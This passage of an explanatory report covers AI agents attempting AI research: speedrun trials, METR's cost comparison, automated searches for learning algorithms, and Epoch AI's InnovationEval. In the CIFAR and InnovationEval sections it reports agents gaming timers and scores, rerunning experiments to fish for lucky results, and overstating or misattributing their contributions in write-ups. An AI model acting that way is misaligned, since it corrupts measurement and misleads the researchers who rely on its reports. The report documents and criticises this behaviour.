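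None of the four agent records was deep, and all were imported or adapted. Cunningham and Shetty take this as a sign that agents mostly find shallow improvements. METR is more cautious in its classification, because most of the recent human records look much the same. If a third of later records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about one time in five. METR also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed, or how much computation they used.

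In June 2026, Wang (2026) credited an AI system from the company Recursive with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3 per cent gain is larger than the two earlier gains that Cunningham and Shetty report.

### Eighteen models on the optimizer track

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because their failures are visible too. Prime Intellect ran its trials on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents had internet access and built heavily on methods published at the time. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. When they required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

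In the August trials, Prime Intellect carried out 153 runs with 18 models, none of which had internet access. Each run used a server with eight H200 chips, and some lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. By then people had a version that needed 2,600 steps, according to a submission still awaiting approval.

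The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps. Its share of the gap between the baseline and the human record was

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Steps after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 3,010 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 3,045 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3,125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3,180 |
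| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 3,160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps is too large for these effects to explain. It also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text, so its long run of 8.7 days doesn't explain the lead either. But closing 82 per cent of the gap usually takes less than 82 per cent of the work, since the last steps tend to be the hardest to save.

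Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer and limiting the size of weight updates. Prime Intellect found that they differed much more in how they tested those ideas. Testing matters because the loss varies between runs. If a change lowers the loss by 0.001 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.0013, an agent that runs the old and new programs once each will see the better one come out worse about 29 per cent of the time. Running each program eight times reduces this to about 6 per cent but takes eight times as much compute, so a good experimenter has to choose which results deserve the extra runs. The stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran eight only when the earlier results justified it, while weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run.

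The instructions slightly overstated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs clustered near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agents also found that two training runs with the same seed differ a little because the chips do not repeat their arithmetic exactly, though this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Comparing two programs on the same seed cancels most of the noise, so an agent that notices this can detect smaller gains for the same money.

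Changes also interact, so a failed experiment shows only that an idea didn't help in that version of the program. Claude Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting after other parts of its program had changed, and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. Once single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Grok 4.5, however, twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

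Some agents ran simulations that needed little compute before starting a training run. Kimi K3, for instance, found constants that made Muon's rescaling almost perfectly even. But the more even rescaling didn't improve the model. Training with these constants ended at a loss of 3.2890, compared with about 3.2869 for the standard ones, and the agent dropped them.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the cause was the set-up or a limit of the models. It also cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench test, in which agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-chip server and recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress.

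### What a one per cent gain costs

An agent can look good on a small budget and poor on a large one, so METR proposed comparing agents with people at equal cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only when the budget is smaller than this.

To estimate what these improvements cost when people make them, METR interviewed two people who had set 25 speedrun records between them. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six of the records, which together cut training time by 9.8 per cent. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled its figures up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. Surprisingly, the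 cost hardly rose as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the other four ranged from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, equivalent to 22 hours of human work, and GPT-5.5 came next with $2,300. By the end of their budgets, Opus 4.8 had improved the program by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have improved it by about 4 per cent.

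The comparison is rough. METR's human price leaves out the cost of chips, whereas most agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments. METR thinks its set-up wasted computation but doubts a cheaper one would change the horizons much, since the agents' progress levelled off. The human price affects the horizons more. If 1 per cent costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400.

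Some of the agents' gains would also have been of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. The rejected changes included stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target, which works only for that exact target. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

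Improvements the models remembered from training could have inflated these results, but METR took steps to prevent this. In earlier trials that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", so METR excluded those runs. When METR asked the models about records set after the March 2026 starting point, none could name any. The six models did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5, which led Prime Intellect's trials, so the best current agents may well have longer horizons.

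### Low-hanging fruit

If an agent can beat a person with $1,000, it might seem that running it twice would give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty explain why it doesn't by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. The share still on the tree is

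λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast as a person, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. Spending $3,000 on the agent alone finds 28.5 per cent of all improvements, and doubling the budget adds only 1.4 percentage points. People alone would find 26 per cent with $3,000 and 45 per cent with $6,000. The agent and people find equal shares at about $3,400, the expenditure horizon. The best plan is to use the agent first and switch to people once an extra dollar spent on them would find as much as an extra dollar spent on the agent.

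In this model, human work removes the same proportion of high and low apples, so it doesn't change how agents compare with people on what remains. Earlier work by agents removes only the low apples, so it does change the comparison. METR's starting program already contained some improvements by agents, including Station's, and these may have shortened the horizons. A stronger AI model can reach higher branches, so Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation to bring a burst of progress that soon levels off. Frequent releases could make these bursts look like a smooth trend.

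In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty guessed that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-optimised program before they stopped making progress. METR's best measured result was shorter, at 22 hours. The model treats each apple as separate, although in Prime Intellect's trials one change often made another useful or useless. It also assumes that people's discoveries do not lead to new ones for agents, although they clearly did in the May trials.

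A person's invention can also bring a far larger gain than the recent pattern suggests. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described cutting the speedrun record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. All the earlier records since January 2025 had together cut the time by 81 per cent, and this one cut the remaining time by 83 per cent. Brunborg noticed that the server's ordinary processors were mostly idle during training and used them to build a huge table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some of the gain comes from quotations and book passages too rare for the model to learn in a short run, but most comes from ordinary text and common short phrases.

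No agent had produced anything comparable, but the idea was also absent from nearly a hundred earlier records, most of them set by people. The leap is also a problem for METR's price of $2,500 per 1 per cent, which depends on progress being fairly regular. In the data METR used, no record since January 2025 had saved more than 8 per cent.

### Fifty-two times faster

Anthropic reports much larger numbers from an internal test that it repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and it calls Claude superhuman at this part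 of research.

Most of the gap between the 52-fold speed-up and METR's 1.5 per cent comes from the starting code. A fourfold speed-up is equivalent to about 140 successive 1 per cent savings. Anthropic's researcher would make each one in less than four minutes, whereas a 1 per cent saving on the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly 300 to 550 times as much by this measure.

Many well-known techniques can speed up code that nobody has optimised. In the speedrun, an agent that knew all the imported and adapted ideas and applied them correctly could have made the original 2024 program about 20 times as fast without inventing anything. Even one routine fix can have a large effect. Cunningham and Shetty mention a 142-fold speed-up on AlgoTune, a test of making programs faster, where the agent replaced plain Python with a standard library for matrix arithmetic. By March 2026,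 the speedrun's dozens of contributors had already made most changes of this sort, so an agent had to find improvements they had overlooked.

The human comparison in Anthropic's test also covers only one working day. Anthropic doesn't report how much a team could speed up the same code in a month, so the result shows that Claude does this work much faster than a person, but not that people couldn't write an equally fast program. Still, the speedup on the same starting code rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year. This large improvement in agents' ability could be useful because researchers write a lot of code that nobody has time to optimise.

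### The CIFAR speedrun

The CIFAR speedrun, a smaller competition, shows the effect of the starting point within a single experiment. Entrants train a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on one A100 chip. Hiverge held the record with a program that took 1.98 seconds. In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts to beat it, without internet access and with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

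Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program. When they started from an older program by Jordan, which takes 2.59 seconds, they cut the measured time by about 23 per cent. This figure overstates what they found, because most of the gain came from shortening Jordan's training schedule, which the testers had lengthened so that the first attempts would reliably reach 94 per cent.

Fable 5 beat the record with a time of 1.83 seconds, a 7.6 per cent improvement. Its program trains first on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on slightly larger ones, and finally on full-size ones. The smaller pictures make the early steps much faster, which more than makes up for the few extra steps the model needs. People had long used this technique on larger images but had never applied it to the CIFAR speedrun. Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea in one of its attempts, but it wrongly recalled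 that existing programs already used it and never tried it.

The automatic timer had recorded a 22 per cent improvement for Fable 5. Much of the difference came from reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Fable 5 moved the work of preparing the training images into a set-up phase that was not timed. It resubmitted essentially the same program many times to try to get a faster machine. It also made the program wait for 60 untimed seconds to let the chip cool, which saved about nine thousandths of a second. All three models tried to change what the timer measured, but Fable 5 did so most often and most inventively.

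In several attempts, this began after Fable 5 had declared its work finished and an automatic message told it to keep improving. In its notes, Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, so it did distinguish these from the tricks with machines and cooling. Its reports were less reliable than its notes. In the final summary of one attempt, it listed parts of Hiverge's program among its own contributions and gave a starting time of 12 seconds, although the program had started at about 2.2 seconds. The testers had to remove the tricks by hand and run the best version 200 times to find out how much it had really gained.

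## Automated search for new learning algorithms

The agents in the speedruns improved programs that people had written. Researchers have been trying to make machines discover whole learning algorithms since before language models could program. In the older method, people define a space of possible programs, and a computer generates many of them, scores each one by training a small model with it, and creates new candidates from the best.

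### Evolving backpropagation

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) started its search from programs that contained no instructions. Each program had three parts. Setup set the starting values, Predict turned an example into an answer, and Learn received the correct answer and could change the program's memory. The researchers allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix. They excluded derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

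In each cycle, the search removed the oldest program, picked a few others at random, and copied the best of those with one random change. The change could add or delete an instruction, replace one of its inputs, or scramble a whole part of the program. The test tasks were so small that one processor core could evaluate up to 10,000 programs a second. The search needed this speed because working programs are extremely rare. On the task of fitting a simple linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method.

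To see whether evolution could find a neural network, Real and colleagues labelled data with "teacher" networks that had random weights. With a single teacher, the search copied the teacher's weights into the program. With 100 different teachers, copying no longer worked, and evolution rediscovered backpropagation to train a two-layer network. However, the researchers had helped the search considerably by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program to match the known solution.

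They removed most of this help in a second experiment, which used pairs of image classes. The best program reached 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The program added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined weights from different stages of training, all techniques that people already used. It also beat only a weak baseline, since the search space could not express convolution, a standard component of good image classifiers.

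The search did adapt to its task. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with three of 30 when training was longer.

### Lion

Three years later Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer alone and found one that people went on to use. They began with AdamW, a version of Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks. For each weight w with gradient g, AdamW keeps two running averages:

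m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Leaving out two small corrections, it then changes the weight by

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw),

where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant that pulls weights towards zero. Lion, the optimizer that came out of the search, needs only one average:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion's sign is +1 or −1, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by exactly η each step. Suppose a weight's gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1. In AdamW, m stays close to zero while √v is about 1, so the weight moves by only about a twentieth of η. Lion moves it back and forth by the full η, so it needs a smaller learning rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra noise helps models perform better on new data. Lion also saves memory because it stores one average instead of two. One image model needed eight chips with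 Lion and 16 with AdamW.

Chen and colleagues searched for programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They first tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. Evolutionary search worked better, but the full search used the equivalent of about 3,000 days on a single Google TPU v2 chip, spread over many chips running in parallel.

Programs also overfitted to the tests: they kept improving on 20-minute training runs while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising candidates on tasks ten times larger. If a candidate beat the baseline there, they tried it on tasks a hundred times larger.

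The researchers had to simplify the winning program by hand to get Lion. They deleted an arcsine that made no difference and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used. They noticed that dividing m by √(m²) gives the sign of m, and they merged two averages, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points and cut the computation needed to train others by up to a factor of five. The gains were smaller for language models, where they would matter most for today's systems. Chen and colleagues trained language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large, high-quality dataset. The models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with a standard optimizer, although they did slightly better on other tests.

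Earlier optimizers also used the sign of the gradient, but averaged differently. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, so Lion's use of them was probably not a fluke. The sign's abrupt jump from −1 to +1 can keep some models from converging, and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a refined version that replaces the jump with a smooth curve.

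### A learning rule made of weights

Lion is a short, readable formula, whereas Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which *Nature* published in 2025, is a learning rule stored in the weights of a neural network. DiscoRL is used to train reinforcement learning agents, meaning the players that are learning. Researchers normally write such rules by hand, as they did with AlphaZero's training formula.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a second network, the meta-network. It receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and computes targets for the agent to move towards. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can discover which things are useful to predict. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are not useful at first. Many agents then learn from it at once, each in its own game. Because every step of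 their learning is differentiable, the system can compute how a small change in the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjust it by gradient descent. The gradient gives the search a direction for each change, whereas an evolutionary search tries changes at random.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes an earlier, small-scale version, in which a rule learned entirely in toy environments carried over to Atari video games. For the new work, Oh and colleagues first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or competed with the best human-designed ones on several of these benchmarks, and that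 performance rose with the number and variety of training games.

Results from independent tests are more mixed. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed rule from the 2010s, on six small tasks, and Disco103 did better on only two. Gaspard's agents were small networks that trained briefly and did not see images, unlike the agents Google DeepMind developed Disco103 for. The finding therefore does not contradict Google DeepMind's original results, but it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on the setting.

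In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how well Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, and DQN recovered when the controls of a simple ball-catching game were reversed halfway through. DQN did slightly better when both methods stored the same amount of old experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better in an earlier comparison, but the two methods had stored different amounts. Because nobody can tell how the rule works by reading its weights, Luo had to freeze and transplant parts of its internal memory to learn what they did.

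### Language models as the source of changes

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) replaces random changes with plausible ones from a language model, as Branwen had suggested, and otherwise keeps the same evolutionary loop. The system stores programs and their scores in a database and puts some of these programs into a prompt. Gemini models then propose changes to the code, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions. High-scoring programs go into later prompts.

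Most of the early results were engineering improvements. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of that time. This kind of change makes the same mathematics run faster without changing the learning algorithm.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve came closer to inventing a learning algorithm in its work on matrix multiplication, though for one very specialised purpose. It was given the bare outline of a program that uses gradient descent to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve designed a better training procedure by changing the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss, among other things. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method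 Volker Strassen published in 1969.

Google DeepMind has also used it on algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information. According to the summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it found a new variant of an established method that outperformed the best existing ones.

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The announcement doesn't mention how well Klarna's engineers had already optimised the code, so the gain may again have come from easy improvements. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

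### Testing hundreds of ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Stanford gave language models more freedom, letting them propose any idea they could put into words. A language model turned each idea into code, and a cluster of GPUs ran the experiment. In the next round, the model received earlier ideas with their scores and either combined the successful ones or tried something different. The search lasted ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round on a post-training task and 80 on a pre-training task.

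The post-training task was to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics within a fixed time. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method in which the model answers each question several times and learns to favour the answers that score above the average for that question. The pre-training task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that started from a slow program.

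| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to target loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training result came from a student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The gap of 0.6 percentage points means little, partly because the search chose its winner by the same validation score that appears in the table. The gain over the baseline is far too large to be a result of this selection. In pre-training, the search made the program 1.8 times as fast, whereas people had made it 17 times as fast over a much longer period.

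Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning post-training recipe in the second round. The recipe dropped two of GRPO's safeguards against large updates, leaving a simpler, older method with carefully tuned settings. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best pre-training program in the ninth round by combining architecture changes, tuning, and an average of weights saved during training.

Plausible ideas were still usually bad. The two Claude models' pre-training ideas ran successfully more than 90 per cent of the time, far more often than random mutations did. But the average idea from Opus 4.5 that went beyond tuning led to a loss of 3.42, worse than the untouched baseline's 3.26. The search succeeded because it could discard hundreds of failures. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stopped finding improvements after a few rounds, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better programs. These models date from 2025, and Si and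 colleagues did not check whether the winning ideas also help larger models.

Si and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to have better ideas. The reward was each idea's experimental score, or zero if the idea failed to run. The average score rose, but the best score did not, and the best score matters more in research because a researcher needs only one very good idea. At the start, 51 of 128 pre-training ideas were one of two simple changes: swapping one standard way of rescaling signals for another, or averaging saved weights. By the end, 119 of 128 were. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model learned to raise its average score by reasoning less and proposing safer ideas.

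### What people supplied

In every one of these searches, people chose where to look, how to measure success and how much to spend.

| Search | Starting point and space | Score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero (image tasks) | Empty programs, basic operations | Accuracy on small image tasks | 10,000 parallel processes, about five days |
| Lion | AdamW, 45 functions | Results of small models, then larger ones | About 3,000 chip-days |
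| Disco103 | Random weights in a network that people designed | Rewards in 103 games | 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours |
| AlphaEvolve | A simple program for the task | Usually written by the user | Varies |
| Stanford search | Working training code, any idea in words | Validation accuracy or loss | Ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas |

Setting up a search can take longer than running it. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours, but such problems often have an obvious score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Si and colleagues had to fix their score during development because models several times changed the architecture in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict.

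Gaspard tried to remove one of the human contributions by replacing DiscoRL's games with 16 randomly generated ones. The resulting rule taught agents better than an untrained rule did in all 26 test games, but it performed worse than DQN in most of them. The experiment was tiny compared with Google DeepMind's, so random games might still work with more computation.

### Whether the AI invented anything

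The case for saying yes is strongest for Lion and DiscoRL. Both rules were new, and each beat strong human-designed methods on at least some tasks. People can also choose a search space without knowing what is in it, as the two million failed random programs show. Human researchers often work on a problem someone else chose, with other people's tools and a fixed budget, and still get credit for what they find.

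The opposing view is that people did much of the inventing before the search began. Real and colleagues admit that their choice of operations still favoured some kinds of algorithm, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards optimizers that resemble existing ones. Lion's search could not have produced certain advanced optimizers, because its list of available functions lacked the ones they need. It was also limited to improving the optimizer, even if that was the wrong thing to improve. After the search, people had to pick out the useful part of the winning program and explain why it worked.

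The question is harder for language models because their training data may already contain the ideas they propose. AutoML-Zero started from empty programs, so any hints came from the people who set up the search. Si and colleagues noticed that some of their models' ideas closely resembled those in papers from the previous three months. They did not assess whether the ideas were new, but the models could have reached them independently if the papers were too recent to be in the training data.

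Lion and DiscoRL are inventions in the narrow sense that each is a new method that beats a strong existing one. They are much weaker evidence that AI can replace the researchers who set up the search. Testing that requires giving an agent the whole project, including deciding what to try and how to judge it.

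## Asking AI agents to invent a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval, a test that gives an agent a whole research project of this kind, and published the first results in October 2026. The agents had to find something as good as a training method that human researchers had recently invented, without having seen the researchers' paper (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

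The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* in January 2026.

### How the hidden method works

SDPO addresses a weakness of GRPO, the baseline in the Stanford search, which favours answers that score above the average of the group of answers to the same question. A test gives answer i a reward r(i), often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and all the answer's tokens share a single number, the advantage:

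A(i) = r(i) − average reward of the group.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so every token of the two that pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token of the six that fail gets −0.25. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A failed program may have been right except for one line, but GRPO penalizes every line equally. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

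The test usually produces more information than this. When a program crashes, for example, the error message may name the line that divided by zero and the input that caused it. SDPO makes use of such messages. The model answers the question as before, and the environment returns its feedback, which can also include a correct answer from the same group if there is one. The same model then reads the question together with the feedback and computes how probable each token of its original answer now seems. It writes no new answer, so this step is quick. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this second role the self-teacher, and the model without the feedback the student. Each token gets its own advantage:

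A(token) = log [P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens)].

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the self-teacher gives it 0.3, the advantage is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. Training then makes the token less likely. If both give it 0.9, the advantage is zero. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should be left out. The self-teacher gave a lower probability than the student only to the few tokens that set the end of the range.

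Training minimises the sum, over all positions in the answer, of

KL(student ‖ self-teacher) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the student and the self-teacher give to each possible next token. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. The optimizer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, because it could otherwise reduce the loss by teaching the self-teacher to ignore the feedback.

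Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest questions. The open model Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of them before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with only a quarter as many generated answers. When they averaged SDPO's advantages over each whole answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less, so both the feedback and the token-by-token credit contributed.

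An agent could have had this idea and still rejected it. In the simplest version, the self-teacher changes along with the student at every step, and training eventually breaks down. That version's best score was 36.1 per cent, well below GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues fixed the problem by making the self-teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, or by keeping the self-teacher close to its starting point. The gain also depends on the size of the model. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older series, so an agent that tested the idea only on a small model could have reached the wrong conclusion.

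*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that the kind of self-distillation SDPO uses can settle on a strictly suboptimal way of answering, and proposes a different loss. The agents in Epoch AI's test therefore had room to improve on SDPO, the human method.

### What the agents found

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the allowance in PostTrainBench, and no internet access. Some training runs in the SDPO paper used four chips for about six hours, so each agent's budget was enough for roughly 125 runs of that size.

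Epoch AI measured success as a share of the human gain:

(agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline).

Only GPT-5.6 Sol's method improved on the baseline; Fable 5's did not. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain when compared at the same number of training steps, but this comparison was generous because its method made training much slower and so used more computing time. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the share fell to 15 per cent. On the programming questions, 15 per cent of SDPO's lead over GRPO would be about one percentage point. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that GPT-5.6 Sol had access to.

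### Reruns and missing credit

Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model).

In the SDPO paper, one version of the method scored 48.8 per cent with a standard error of 0.7 points over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between single runs. With that much noise, reporting the best of ten runs of an unchanged program would add about 1.9 points on average, a quarter of SDPO's gain over GRPO. Epoch AI's set-up may have had more or less noise.

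The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, though they cannot tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out.

The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. No individual statement was plainly false, so a reader would have had to examine the experiments to learn that the method was unhelpful or already known. This checking takes up some of the time a research group saves by using the agent.

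Other AI-written research has similar problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that a December 2026 assessment found integrity defects in 84 per cent of 135 AI-generated papers. Only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set.

### When the models knew the answer

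While Epoch AI was finishing its report, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI couldn't use these models to test invention, but it could use them to see what happens when an agent doesn't need to come up with the idea itself.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work, although the agent had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with the text of the original paper. None of these runs matched the result Hübotter and colleagues had published.

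Part of the difficulty therefore lies in execution. Fable 5.1 may have retreated because it built the unstable version of SDPO, saw it lose to the baseline and blamed the idea, though Epoch AI's summary does not identify the cause. The agents in Prime Intellect's trials made the same kind of mistake when they dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run.

InnovationEval has so far covered only one human invention, with a few runs. It is also a hard test, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have come up with SDPO either, and nobody knows how many would have reached 15 per cent of its gain, because no human group worked under the same conditions. The results show that these agents could not match a good recent paper, but not how they compare with an average researcher.

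### Two unpublished research questions

The agents in InnovationEval still had a score to improve. Many research questions have no such score, so someone has to judge the quality of the answer. The judges are usually anonymous conference reviewers, and some AI-written papers have met their standards. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop.

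Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider this weak evidence. The NeurIPS conference twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers for the central question of a paper they had written but not yet made public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper, and the researchers graded its work as if they were reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

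Both questions came from NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The Personas question was whether researchers can split a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights.

The other question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. A user supplies rows with known answers, and the model predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows differ too much from the old ones, the predictions get worse without any warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but stays silent when the data change without reducing accuracy. The design also had to use a property of these models that ordinary classifiers lack.

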